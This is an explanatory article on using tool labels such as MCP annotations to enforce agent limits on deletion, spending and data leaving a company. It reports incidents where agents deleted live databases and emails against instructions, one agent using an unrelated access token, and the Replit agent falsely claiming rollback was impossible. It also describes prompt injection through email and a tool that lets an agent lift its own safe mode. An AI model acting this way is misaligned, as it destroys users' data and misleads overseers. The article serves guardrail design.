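# Setting limits on AI agents with labels such as "destructive", "costly" and "external-facing"

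## What people ask for and what an agent's actions look like

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, usually over many steps. A tool is a function in another program, such as a mail system or a database, that the model can request by name. People set limits on an agent in everyday language, such as "don't delete anything", "don't spend much" or "keep this inside the company". But each action the agent takes is a short structured message containing a tool's name and some arguments, and a message that wipes a customer table may contain none of the words the user typed. Developers connect the limits to the actions with labels, which are machine-readable statements about what a tool or a single call does, such as "destructive", "costly" or "external-facing".

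Such limits matter only once the model can act. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes working with a model that has no tools. The model suggests a list of steps, and the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email. A user who carries out the steps can stop at a bad one, but when software carries them out, a bad step has to be stopped some other way.

### Tools, hosts and servers

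The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a widely used standard for offering tools to agents. The host is the application the user works in, for instance a chat program or a code editor. It runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls. A server is a program that offers tools, and whoever writes or runs it is the tool provider. (The host talks to each server through a component with the name "client", and many sources say "client" when they mean the whole host.) An exchange goes like this:

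1. The host asks each server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, a description in plain language and a schema for the arguments.
3. The host passes the definitions to the model together with the user's request.
4. The model picks a tool and writes a tool call.
5. The host forwards the call to the server, which runs it and returns a result for the model to read.

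The last two steps repeat until the model stops calling tools. Here is a definition of a tool named run_query, which works on a company database. It is modeled on an example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification on tools.

```json
{
  "name": "run_query",
  "description": "Run an SQL query on the company database",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
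    "properties": {
      "query": { "type": "string", "description": "The SQL text" }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

And here is a call to it, without the protocol metadata that every request also carries:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "run_query",
    "arguments": {
      "query": "DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2020-01-01'"
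    }
  }
}
```

SQL is the standard language for working with databases. A query that starts with SELECT normally just reads rows, but this one removes every customer whose last order was before 2020. The tool's definition is the same in both cases, and its only argument is free text, so nobody can tell from the definition whether the next call will read data or destroy it.

The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model finds and calls them based on the conversation so far. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for security policies and user consent, and keeps the full conversation from the servers. This is good for privacy, but it also means that when a user types "don't delete anything" into a chat, the server with the delete tool normally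 receives only a tool name and arguments, not the user's instruction. Unless the server has its own safeguard, either the host has to stop the call or the model has to refrain from making it.

Models sometimes act when they should refrain, whether by mistake or because of prompt injection, which is text planted in content the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, prompt injection works because models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those an attacker has put in a web page, an email or a calendar event. An office assistant that reads email can therefore receive planted instructions from anyone who has the address.

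### Eight tools and four sentences

Suppose an office assistant has the eight tools in this table.

| Tool | Main arguments | What a call does |
|---|---|---|
| search_web | search text | Sends the text to a search engine and returns results |
| read_mail | folder or message | Returns messages from the user's mailbox |
| send_mail | recipients, text, attachments | Sends a message |
| list_files | folder | Returns the names of files |
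| move_to_trash | file | Moves a file to a trash folder, where the user can restore it |
| delete_file | file | Removes a file with no way back |
| run_query | SQL text | Runs any SQL statement on the company database |
| place_order | item, quantity, price | Buys something on the company's account |

Its user gives it four instructions: "look at anything you like", "never delete anything for good", "ask me before you spend more than 50 dollars" and "nothing leaves the company". A human assistant could follow these, but none of them mentions a tool or divides the eight tools cleanly into allowed and forbidden.

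Permission to "look at anything you like" clearly covers read_mail and list_files. It covers run_query when the SQL reads data but not when it deletes data. Most people would also count a web search as looking, although search_web, unlike the other reading tools, sends the user's words to another company.

In everyday speech, both move_to_trash and delete_file "delete" a file. The words "for good" are meant to distinguish them, but do so only until someone empties the trash. If the system empties it automatically after 30 days, moving a file there leads to permanent deletion, which the user may or may not have had in mind. run_query can also delete data. A DELETE statement is the obvious case, but an UPDATE statement that overwrites every phone number with a blank also erases the phone numbers, even though it deletes no rows.

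The spending limit has to apply to the price in the call to place_order, the one tool for buying things, because the same tool orders a 12-dollar box of pens and a 900-dollar chair. The user has not said whether the 50-dollar limit applies to each order or to the whole day, or whether it includes shipping. The agent can also spend money through send_mail, if the message accepts a supplier's quote.

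Whether an action breaks "Nothing leaves the company" depends on what is sent and who receives it. An agent would use send_mail to send the same message to a colleague or a customer, but only the one to the customer leaves the company. Placing an order discloses something about the company to the supplier, and searching for "redundancy terms Leeds office" discloses rather more to the search engine. Taken literally, the instruction forbids search_web altogether, which contradicts "look at anything you like". The user probably means that nothing confidential may leave, in which case somebody has to decide what is confidential.

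### Deletions that instructions did not prevent

The best-documented failures so far involve deletion. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with the agent on Replit, a platform where people create software by describing it in a chat. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which meant no changes to live systems, but the agent erased the live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

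The freeze was only an instruction in a chat. In its own account, SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and says that enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible" within Replit's architecture. Development work and live data shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had not realised, and the agent could write to it. The platform had no rule to block writes during the freeze, so it passed the destructive commands to the database like any others.

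Afterwards, the agent generated text saying that it had panicked and that Lemkin could not roll the database back. He recovered the data himself, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is also generated text, and this one was wrong about a checkable fact, so its mention of panic is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

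Masad announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes without altering their code. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. The separation is the stronger measure, because Replit's documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the live database. The agent reads live data through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database, such as dropping a column, still reach the live one when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags those that could remove data and waits for approval. For this one database, Replit has come close to building "look at anything you like" and "never delete anything for good" into the system, so these limits no longer depend on how the agent interprets the chat.

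A case from February 2026 is closer to the office assistant. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reported that the agent, which had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, removed more than 200 emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her explanation, in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, was that the larger inbox had filled the model's context window, the limited text it can process at once. The software then compressed the earlier conversation to make room and apparently lost the instruction. This explanation is plausible but unproven. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when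 Yue asked, the agent said it did remember the instruction, but that answer is no better as evidence than the Replit agent's claim that it panicked.

The word "delete" also caused confusion. According to news reports, the agent deleted mail, but the screenshot that Willison (2026) reproduced shows a comment in one of its commands about trashing "EVERYTHING in inbox" older than a certain date. Yue had allowed neither, so the difference hardly mattered in this case. If a user had only said "never delete anything for good", it would have determined whether the agent broke the limit.

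Two months later the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. Founder Jer Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent took an access token from an unrelated file and sent one request to Railway, the firm's hosting provider. Nine seconds later the database volume was gone, along with the backups stored in it. Abdelwahab confirms the request and the token in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups within 30 minutes of its chief executive reaching Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire,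 deletes company's entire database*. Crane and Railway still disagree on some points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, while Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

This agent had a written rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of source code, but the agent did the damage by sending a web request with the operation volumeDelete, which has nothing to do with git. The rule's wording therefore did not cover the action, though its purpose obviously did. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model. He wants the enforcement in the token system and in the code that handles destructive operations.

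Railway's fix changed an action's effect without changing its name, which makes it harder to judge what an action does from its name. Before the incident, a customer who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the 48-hour window for the API as well. The operation is still called volumeDelete, but the instruction "never delete anything for good" would have ruled it out in mid-April and arguably allowed it by May.

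Incidents that spread on social media show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. SmarterArticles also reports on an experiment from October 2026 by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. Across thousands of test runs, agents exceeded their users' authorization in 19.2 percent of cases. A rate from test scenarios does not apply directly to an ordinary office, but this one is far too high to treat the Lemkin, Yue and Crane incidents as rare exceptions.

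### Three ways to connect words and calls

The oldest approach is to list tools by name, for example allowing read_mail, blocking delete_file and asking before place_order. Such a list is quick to write and easy to check, but it needs continual upkeep. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server may change its list of tools over time, and tool names need only be unique within one server, so two servers can each offer a different tool called search. A list of names also can't separate calls to the same tool by their arguments, so with run_query the user must either block every lookup or permit every deletion.

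Labels let rules depend on what a tool does instead of what it is called. Once someone marks delete_file as destructive and writes a rule that destructive calls need approval, a policy engine, a program that checks each call against the rules before it runs, applies that rule to every tool with the label, including tools added later. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has four such labels, called annotations, for whether a tool only reads, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside systems. But somebody has to attach the labels and get them right. According to the MCP blog, many servers ship without any, and a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. A label would also have done little for PocketOS if it applied only to the command-line tool that sent the request, because a command line, like run_query, can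 do almost anything.

Alternatively, a second model can read the user's instructions and judge each call. This requires no vocabulary agreed in advance, and the second model might well detect that an UPDATE that overwrites fields with blanks amounts to a deletion. But it adds delay and expense to every call, and the second model can misread an instruction or be misled by planted text, just as the agent can.

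## Choosing the labels

A rule based only on labels must treat two tools alike if their labels are the same, so the choice of labels determines which limits can be enforced. For example, if no label distinguishes moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently, no such rule can allow one and block the other.

### The four annotations in MCP

The four MCP annotations date from March 2025, and none have been added since. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to them in the current revision of the specification, 2026-07-28. The definitions and defaults in this table come from the schema for that revision, and the examples in the last column come from the MCP blog. An approval prompt is a question that blocks a call until a person answers it.

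| Annotation | Meaning of true | Meaning of false | Default | What a host might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool "does not modify its environment" | The tool may modify it | false | Skip the approval prompt |
| destructiveHint | The tool "may perform destructive updates" | The tool "performs only additive updates" | true | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has "no additional effect" | A repeat may have a further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
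| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with an "open world" of outside parties | The tool deals with a closed set of things | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

The destructiveHint and idempotentHint labels matter only when readOnlyHint is false, because a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything and can safely run twice. A rule based on destructiveHint therefore has to check readOnlyHint first. Otherwise, if the provider of list_files sets readOnlyHint to true and leaves out the rest, destructiveHint defaults to true, and a rule that requires user approval whenever destructiveHint is true will require it for every file listing.

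The defaults are deliberately cautious. A host that follows them assumes that a tool without annotations changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties. Here is how the provider of delete_file could annotate it:

```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": true,
  "idempotentHint": true,
  "openWorldHint": false
}
```

idempotentHint is true because deleting the same file a second time does no further damage. Applied to all eight tools of the office assistant, the schema's definitions give the following labels. A dash means that the annotation has no meaning for that tool.

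| Tool | readOnlyHint | destructiveHint | idempotentHint | openWorldHint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_web | true | – | – | true |
| read_mail | true | – | – | false |
| list_files | true | – | – | false |
| send_mail | false | false | false | true |
| place_order | false | false | false | true |
| move_to_trash | false | true | true | false |
| delete_file | false | true | true | false |
| run_query | false | true | false | false |

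Some of these labels look odd. The tools for sending a message and placing an order are not destructive under the definition because they only add something, even though nobody can unsend an email. Moving a file to the trash is destructive because taking it out of its folder is not an additive update. run_query is labeled for the worst it can do.

Because some of the four annotations depend on readOnlyHint, they can distinguish only ten kinds of tool: two that only read and eight that write. The office assistant's tools fall into five of these. move_to_trash and delete_file have identical labels, as do send_mail and place_order, but the user's limits on deletion and spending require distinguishing the tools in each pair.

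### Two other vocabularies

The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) has long sorted the actions in its services. Its access-control system, IAM, assigns each action one of five access levels. List covers seeing that something exists, and Read covers seeing what is in it. Write covers creating, changing and deleting. Permissions management covers changing who has access, and Tagging covers changing only the tags that customers attach to their resources. Even changing a tag may give somebody access, because companies can tie access rights to tags.

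For the office assistant, these levels are coarser than the MCP annotations in a way that matters, because five of the eight tools fall under Write, including both send_mail and delete_file. AWS does, however, have a separate level for changing permissions, which no MCP annotation covers. An agent that shares a folder with an outside address doesn't alter the files or send them anywhere, but the contents can then leave the company.

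AWS and MCP both start from what the software does. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang et al., 2024) starts from consequences that people care about. Zhang and colleagues developed a taxonomy of the effects of actions in phone apps through workshops with experts, then collected examples of actions that users see as having a real impact. The taxonomy's categories include whether an action can be undone and whether it affects other people. Language models judged the effects of actions better with the taxonomy than without it, but they remained unreliable on the subtler categories, and richer labels are of little use if they are often wrong.

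| The user's sentence | MCP annotations | AWS access levels | Impact taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "look at anything you like" | readOnlyHint | List and Read | Actions without lasting effects |
| "never delete anything for good" | destructiveHint, which also catches the trash | Write, which also catches email | Actions that nobody can undo, though not all of these are deletions |
| "ask me before you spend more than 50 dollars" | Nothing | Nothing | An effect on the user, without an amount |
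| "nothing leaves the company" | openWorldHint, roughly | Nothing for sending, Permissions management for sharing | An effect on others, without the recipient or the content |

Only the permission to look around fits all three. It is also the limit that users can already switch on in a real product. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog, about 17 percent of users of GitHub's MCP server enable its read-only mode. The blog also says that, as of March 2026, no known host let users filter tools by their annotations.

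### What counts as external-facing

In MCP, openWorldHint is true if a tool deals with an open set of outside parties and false if the set is closed. The schema's examples are a web search tool (open) and a memory tool (closed). The hint is therefore true for search_web. It is also true for send_mail, because anyone with an address can receive a message.

OpenAI, whose ChatGPT and coding agent Codex both connect to MCP servers, has published two definitions of its own. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* defines the hint as true for tools that reach "the public internet or open-ended external entities", including web search. A tool confined to one private account or workspace can be marked false, even if another company hosts the service. OpenAI's *Plugins* has broader guidelines, which developers must follow to get into the public directory. These require the hint to be true for tools that interact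 with "external systems, accounts, public platforms" or that create publicly visible content.

| Tool | MCP schema | OpenAI, server instructions | OpenAI, plugin guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_web | true | true | true |
| send_mail to any address | true | true | true |
| send_mail to colleagues only | false | false | true if another company hosts the mail |
| read_mail | false | false | true if another company hosts the mail |

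search_web and the ordinary send_mail come out the same everywhere. The wordings part ways over private accounts on somebody else's computers, which describes most office software. The MCP maintainers concede that "external" might mean outside the corporate network or merely beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. A company that writes a rule over openWorldHint has to decide which it means and check that its servers follow the same reading.

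Even with an agreed wording, openWorldHint would be a poor fit for "nothing leaves the company", because it covers both data going out and untrusted text coming in. search_web does both, since it sends out a query and brings back results. send_mail sends data out. read_mail mainly brings text in, some of it from strangers. Yet the hint can be false for read_mail under the schema and under OpenAI's server instructions, because a mailbox is a bounded private account. A host that used the hint to decide which output to distrust would then trust the inbox, the most likely place for planted instructions. The maintainers advise treating anything external as a possible source of untrusted content, but that doesn't help if the label marks the mailbox as internal.

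OpenAI handles outgoing data partly through a different annotation. Its plugin guidelines require developers to label as a write action anything that sends data outside the current boundary, such as posting messages, sending emails or uploading files. The host can then ask the user first or show a preview. A web search also sends data outside, but OpenAI describes it as read-only. A search for "redundancy terms Leeds office" would therefore count as harmless reading, even if it revealed confidential plans. A user with such plans would want separate labels for "sends data out" and "brings outside text in".

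### What counts as destructive

"Destructive" has at least three different meanings. It can mean that an action removes or overwrites something, that the action can't be undone, or that undoing it would take money or a day of someone's work.

| Action | Removes or overwrites something | Nobody can undo it | Undoing it is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving over a document that keeps old versions | Yes | No | No |
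| move_to_trash | Yes | Not until someone empties the trash | No |
| delete_file | Yes | Yes | – |
| Deleting rows from a database with a fresh backup | Yes | No | Yes, someone has to restore the backup |
| send_mail | No | Yes | – |
| place_order for a chair with a return fee | No | No | Yes, the fee |

MCP's destructiveHint follows the first of these meanings, as the contrast with "additive" makes clear. OpenAI asks developers to set the same hint when a tool can cause "irreversible or difficult to reverse outcomes", which covers the other two. Some tools therefore get opposite labels under the two definitions. For example, move_to_trash is destructive only under the MCP schema, and send_mail only under a literal reading of OpenAI's wording. A host that receives destructiveHint: true from an unfamiliar server can't determine which definition the provider used.

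A user who says "never delete anything for good" means actions that remove something and can't be undone, so a rule for this limit needs both properties. A rule that used only the MCP definition would also block moving something to the trash, which can be undone, and one that used only OpenAI's would also block sending email, which removes nothing.

Reversibility also depends on time and on who does the reversing. After Railway changed volumeDelete in the spring, a deletion could be reversed for 48 hours, which may be too short for an owner who is on holiday. When PocketOS lost its database, the hosting provider could undo the deletion but the customer could not. "The user can restore it for 30 days" is a better label than "reversible" because it includes who can undo the action and for how long, though it becomes wrong if the provider changes the period.

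### Money, confidential data and failed calls

No MCP annotation covers spending. A label for it would at least separate place_order from send_mail, though applying the 50-dollar threshold would still require the price from the call's arguments. Alternatively, the server can send the user a question through the host, using an MCP feature called elicitation. In the current revision, the server answers the call with a request for more input, and the host repeats the call with the user's reply attached. In the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says its tools could use this to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. The server may well have the full price, including shipping. But it doesn't have the 50-dollar threshold, which the user mentioned only in the chat, so it would have to request confirmation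 for the 12-dollar box of pens as well.

The annotations also have no label for confidentiality, so they don't distinguish a tool that returns the canteen menu from one that returns salaries. A rule meant to keep confidential data inside the company would therefore have to treat either every outgoing message as a possible leak or none of them.

The outcome can also be wrong when each call works as described. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but the total is over budget, so the agent cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the user has paid 900 euros for a trip that is not happening.

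They list eight such anomalies, work out what a tool would have to offer for software to rule each one out, and check whether MCP annotations can express that requirement. Several examples in the table below are theirs, and the rest use the office assistant.

| Anomaly | Example | What would rule it out | In MCP annotations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | An order times out, the agent tries again, and two chairs arrive | A way for the tool to recognise the repeat | Limited |
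| Missing effect | The agent assumes the timed-out order went through, and no chair arrives | A reliable way to look up the outcome, and joint completion of linked actions | No |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent triggers a refund for a payment that may never have happened | Settling the outcome before undoing anything | No |
| Residue | The trip is off but the flight remains | A cancellation that works, or a provisional booking | No |
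| Premature effect | A job offer goes out, and then the manager refuses approval | A preview or a hold | No |
| Contaminated effect | Invitations name a meeting room whose reservation the agent later cancels | A record of which actions depend on which | No |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible changes to one document | Coordination over the shared document | No |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the company then withdraws | Control over who sees the offer, and when | No |

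The one partial entry is idempotentHint. An honest provider sets it to false for place_order, which signals that the host shouldn't repeat the call blindly. But after a timeout, the label doesn't show whether the order exists. The host needs either an order number that it can send again, so that the shop can detect the repeat, or a way to look the order up. Trofimov and Novikov also argue that one scale from reversible to irreversible can't replace these distinctions. Additions to a counter can happen in any order, but an accidental repeat makes the count wrong. Repeating a deletion does no harm, but it matters whether the deletion comes before or after somebody else's edit.

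Seven "no" answers are a harsh result, partly because the test is demanding. It asks whether software could exclude the anomaly in general, and a warning can help a user without doing that. The catalogue also leaves out security and policy violations, so it does not cover confidentiality. Its most useful idea for choosing labels concerns residue. Instead of marking an action as reversible, a provider could name the action that reverses it and state when that works. For the office assistant, this would show that the user can restore a file from the trash but none of the agent's eight tools can.

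### Proposals for new annotations

Anyone who wants to change MCP writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal, or SEP. Two open ones bear directly on these gaps.

SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", comes from Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, who ran into the gaps while operating MCP in production. The clearest view of its labels is a trial toolkit that Kapil Sharma of Microsoft submitted under his user name, kapil8811, in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. Servers can use it to declare:

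- the kind of data involved, such as health records, personal details, financial data or login credentials
- where a tool's inputs and outputs end up
- how severe the outcome of a call may be
- who or what the data came from
- signs of malicious activity.

If labels described both the data and its destination, a rule that "nothing leaves the company" could stop an agent from sending salary data to a customer but still let it place the lunch order. These labels would help less with the spending limit, because "financial" here describes data. A bank statement would carry the label, but an order for a chair might not. The proposal also covers how labels travel with data through a session.

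SEP-1984, "Comprehensive Tool Annotations", aims at governance and the user interface. The maintainer Jonathan Hefner objected to an early draft because it wasn't clear to him how the new annotations would change a host's behavior.

Neither proposal is part of MCP, so a company that needs a label for spending this year will have to make its own. MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists both as drafts, and in late November 2026 neither was among the accepted and final proposals on MCP's index. Under MCP's current rules, a proposal needs a sponsor, normally a working group, and a working prototype, and then more than half of the core maintainers have to vote for it. A proposal with no sponsor after 180 days goes dormant. The group that discusses annotations is an interest group, which can recommend changes but would have to start a working group to sponsor one. In November, MCP still listed as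 an open question whether the protocol should have a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary.

The maintainers use five questions, which they call tentative, to judge a new annotation. The same questions can help in judging a custom label, such as "spends money".

1. *What would a host do differently?* It would check the price and perhaps ask the user, so the label passes.
2. *Does the label need trust to be useful?* A display title is useful from anyone, because the worst case is a bad name. readOnlyHint from an unknown server is useless for skipping an approval prompt. "Spends money" lies in between: a host can act on the warning from any server, but can't rely on its absence.
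3. *Could `_meta` hold it?* Tool definitions have a `_meta` field, in which anyone can store extra data under a name such as `com.example/spendsMoney`. This works if one company runs both the host and the servers. Off-the-shelf hosts will ignore a key they don't recognise.
4. *Does it help with combinations of tools?* Not much. "Sends data out" does better, because its importance depends on what else the agent has read.
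5. *Is it a hint or a contract?* If the company can't tolerate a single order above 50 dollars, it should set that limit on the payment account. A hint should still be useful when some servers get it wrong.

Hefner's objection is in effect the same as the first question, which deserves the most weight because a label that changes no decision still takes work to attach and can still be wrong.

### A procedure for choosing

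The following steps start from the limits and add labels only where a decision depends on them.

1. For each tool, write down what should happen under the user's limits: run the call, ask first or refuse.
2. Look for two tools that need different decisions but have the same labels. Add a label that separates them.
3. Define the label so that two people would apply it to a borderline tool in the same way. A number often helps.
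4. Take away each label in turn. If every decision stays the same, leave it out.

The office assistant needs a label for permanent loss because moving data to the trash and deleting it permanently require different decisions. One possible definition is "removes or overwrites data that the user cannot restore a week later". Moving a file to a trash folder that empties after 30 days would not get this label, but deleting a database volume that can be restored for only 48 hours would. Orders need a label for spending, and the limit on data leaving the company needs a label for outgoing data.

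| Label | Tools | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss | delete_file, run_query | Refuse |
| Spends money | place_order | Ask if the price is above 50 dollars |
| Sends data out | search_web, send_mail, place_order | Ask, unless the recipient is inside the company |

The last row raises the old conflict over web searches. No definition can resolve it, so somebody has to ask the user about such searches.

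By the fourth step, idempotentHint has no role in the user's limits, although the host may use it for retries. Whether to keep readOnlyHint depends on how the user wants to handle harmless changes, such as moving a file to the trash, which none of the four sentences covers. If the assistant may make those changes freely, readOnlyHint affects no decision and can be dropped. It becomes the most important label if the user would rather approve every change.

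The assistant is not allowed to use run_query even to look up a customer's phone number, because the tool can also delete data. This is the obvious weakness, and rewording the labels won't fix it while each label applies to a whole tool.

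## Labelling tools and single calls

The tool provider fills in the MCP annotations, and a company can add labels of its own. In both cases, someone has to go through the tools and decide which labels apply. The table labels the office assistant's tools with the four annotations and the three labels needed for its user's limits: "permanent loss", "spends money" and "sends data out". "Open" and "closed" stand for openWorldHint, and "repeatable" for idempotentHint.

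| Tool | Labels | Reasons | What a careful person might object |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_web | Read-only, open, sends data out | It changes nothing, but the query goes to an outside company | Each search may cost money |
| read_mail | Read-only, closed | It returns messages from one private account | Opening a message may mark it as read or send a receipt |
| list_files | Read-only, closed | It returns names from the company's own folders | Little, unless outside partners share the folders |
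| send_mail | Writes, not destructive, not repeatable, open, sends data out | It adds a message, a repeat sends a second copy, and anyone can be the recipient | Nobody can unsend it, so it is destructive |
| move_to_trash | Writes, destructive, repeatable, closed | It takes a file out of its folder, and a repeat finds the file already gone | The user can restore the file, so it is not destructive |
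| delete_file | Writes, destructive, repeatable, closed, permanent loss | It leaves no copy, and a repeat has nothing left to delete | If a colleague has saved a new file under the same name, a repeat deletes that too |
| run_query | Writes, destructive, not repeatable, closed, permanent loss | SQL can remove rows, and running "raise all prices by 10 percent" twice raises them twice | Nearly every real call may be a lookup |
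| place_order | Writes, not destructive, not repeatable, open, spends money, sends data out | It adds an order, a repeat buys a second chair, and the supplier learns what the company buys | With a single fixed supplier, it is closed |

If read_mail marks messages as read, it changes the mailbox, so a strict labeller would set readOnlyHint to false. The user might then have to approve every look at the inbox, which is too much trouble just to keep the unread count accurate. It would be better for the provider to fetch messages without marking them as read, which most mail systems allow.

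Other objections are about the definitions, so a test run doesn't settle them. *Filesystem MCP Server*, by LLLeoLi, reproduces the README of the MCP project's reference server for files, which has a short note beside each tool's values. The README labels move_file destructive and gives the reason as "Deletes source file", although the contents survive at the new location, as they do with move_to_trash. In its review checklist for connectors (MCP servers that users can add to its assistant Claude), Anthropic asks for destructiveHint on tools that "modify or delete data". That is broader than MCP's own definition, which excludes tools that only add something, such as one that appends a line to a document.

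openWorldHint has a similar problem. On OpenAI's developer forum, Hyunje_kim, in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, asked how to set the hints for an app. One reply, apparently from somebody at OpenAI, conceded that openWorldHint "isn't super well-defined" and tied it to effects that someone other than the current user can see. By that test search_web is closed, although OpenAI's own server instructions list web search as open. Deleting a file from a shared folder would be open, because colleagues would notice.

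A one-line reason beside each value, as in the filesystem README, shows later readers which definition the labeller had in mind. OpenAI requires every plugin submission to include a detailed justification for three of the hints.

### One tool, many actions

A label on a tool has to hold for every call to it, so an honest provider labels for the worst case. In *SEP-1862*, Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of a tool called manage_files, which must be labelled destructive even though some of its calls only read. As a result, he says, users get confirmation dialogs for harmless calls, and models steer away from tools marked destructive.

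run_query is the office assistant's version of manage_files. Suppose the assistant sends 40 queries a day and one of them deletes something. If destructive calls need approval, the user sees 40 prompts, and has probably stopped reading them by the time the deletion arrives. Labelling for the typical call would be worse, because the one deletion would then run as harmless reading.

The reference filesystem server has the same problem. Its edit_file tool takes a dryRun argument that shows the proposed changes without making them, and the README recommends always previewing first. But edit_file is labelled destructive whatever the arguments. A host that asks for approval before every destructive call would ask once for the preview and again for the edit, so an agent that previews each edit would cause twice as many prompts as one that doesn't.

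### Splitting the tool

The simplest remedy is to give each kind of action its own tool. Under the checklist for Anthropic's directory, reviewers reject any tool that accepts both reading and writing requests, such as a catch-all api_request that takes the type of request as an argument, even if its description explains which uses are safe. Ideally, creating, updating and deleting also have separate tools. In Claude, tools labelled read-only can run without a prompt for each call, while those labelled destructive always prompt. OpenAI also recommends focused tools, such as list_projects and update_project, over one tool with many unrelated modes.

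Database providers have already split tools like run_query. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* marks the general SQL tool for its AlloyDB database as destructive and not idempotent. Google Cloud also offers a separate tool, execute_sql_readonly, for queries that only read from another of its databases, Cloud SQL. Supabase instead has a read-only mode for its whole server. In that mode, SQL runs under a database account without write permission, and the server switches off its other tools that make changes, such as the one for deleting branches. This is a strong arrangement because the database refuses a DELETE statement even if the model sends one, so the label no longer depends on anyone's reading of the query.

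The office assistant could have two tools, read_database and change_database, instead of run_query. Looking up a phone number would then need no approval, and the rule against permanent loss would block only change_database. The assistant still couldn't add a new customer, because change_database can also delete. To allow that, the provider would need a third tool that only adds rows. Each split gives the provider another definition to maintain and the model another tool to choose from.

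Splitting a tool in two works for some limits but not others. A mail server could offer one tool for writing to colleagues, which rejects outside addresses, and another for writing to anyone. But a provider can't sensibly split place_order at 50 dollars, because the next customer's threshold might be 200. And a company that uses somebody else's server can split that server's tools only by putting its own program in front of them.

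### Labelling by argument

A program can also label a single call based on its arguments, as an open-source server for Supabase databases does. According to alexander-zuev, its *execute_postgresql* tool runs read statements directly, but requires an "unsafe mode" for INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE, and confirmation for high-risk actions. Archestra, a site that lists MCP servers, describes the tiers as safe, write and destructive.

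A check that goes only by the type of statement would sort some queries to the company database as follows.

| Query | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE id = 41` | Read | Reads one phone number |
| `SELECT purge_inactive_customers()` | Read | Runs a function stored in the database, which may delete rows |
| `INSERT INTO customers (name) VALUES ('Okafor')` | Write | Adds a customer |
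| `UPDATE customers SET phone = ''` | Write | Erases every phone number |
| `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 41` | Write | Removes one customer |

The second row has a wrongly safe label, which marks something harmful as harmless. The "write" type doesn't help much in enforcing "never delete anything for good" either, because it covers both adding a customer and erasing all the phone numbers. A better check would examine the contents of the statement, but somebody has to write that check for each database and keep it up to date.

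The tool's description includes an instruction for the model to turn on unsafe mode by calling another tool, live_dangerously. Unless the host requires the user's approval for that call, the agent can take the server out of safe mode by itself. The author stopped actively maintaining the server after Supabase released its own, whose read-only mode relies on database permissions.

Labelling by argument works much better when the arguments are structured. The host can then compare the recipients of send_mail with the company's domain, or work out the cost of an order. But if the price argument is per item, a check on the price alone could let through an order over the spending limit, such as five boxes of pens at 12 dollars each, which cost 60 dollars.

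### Asking the server before the call

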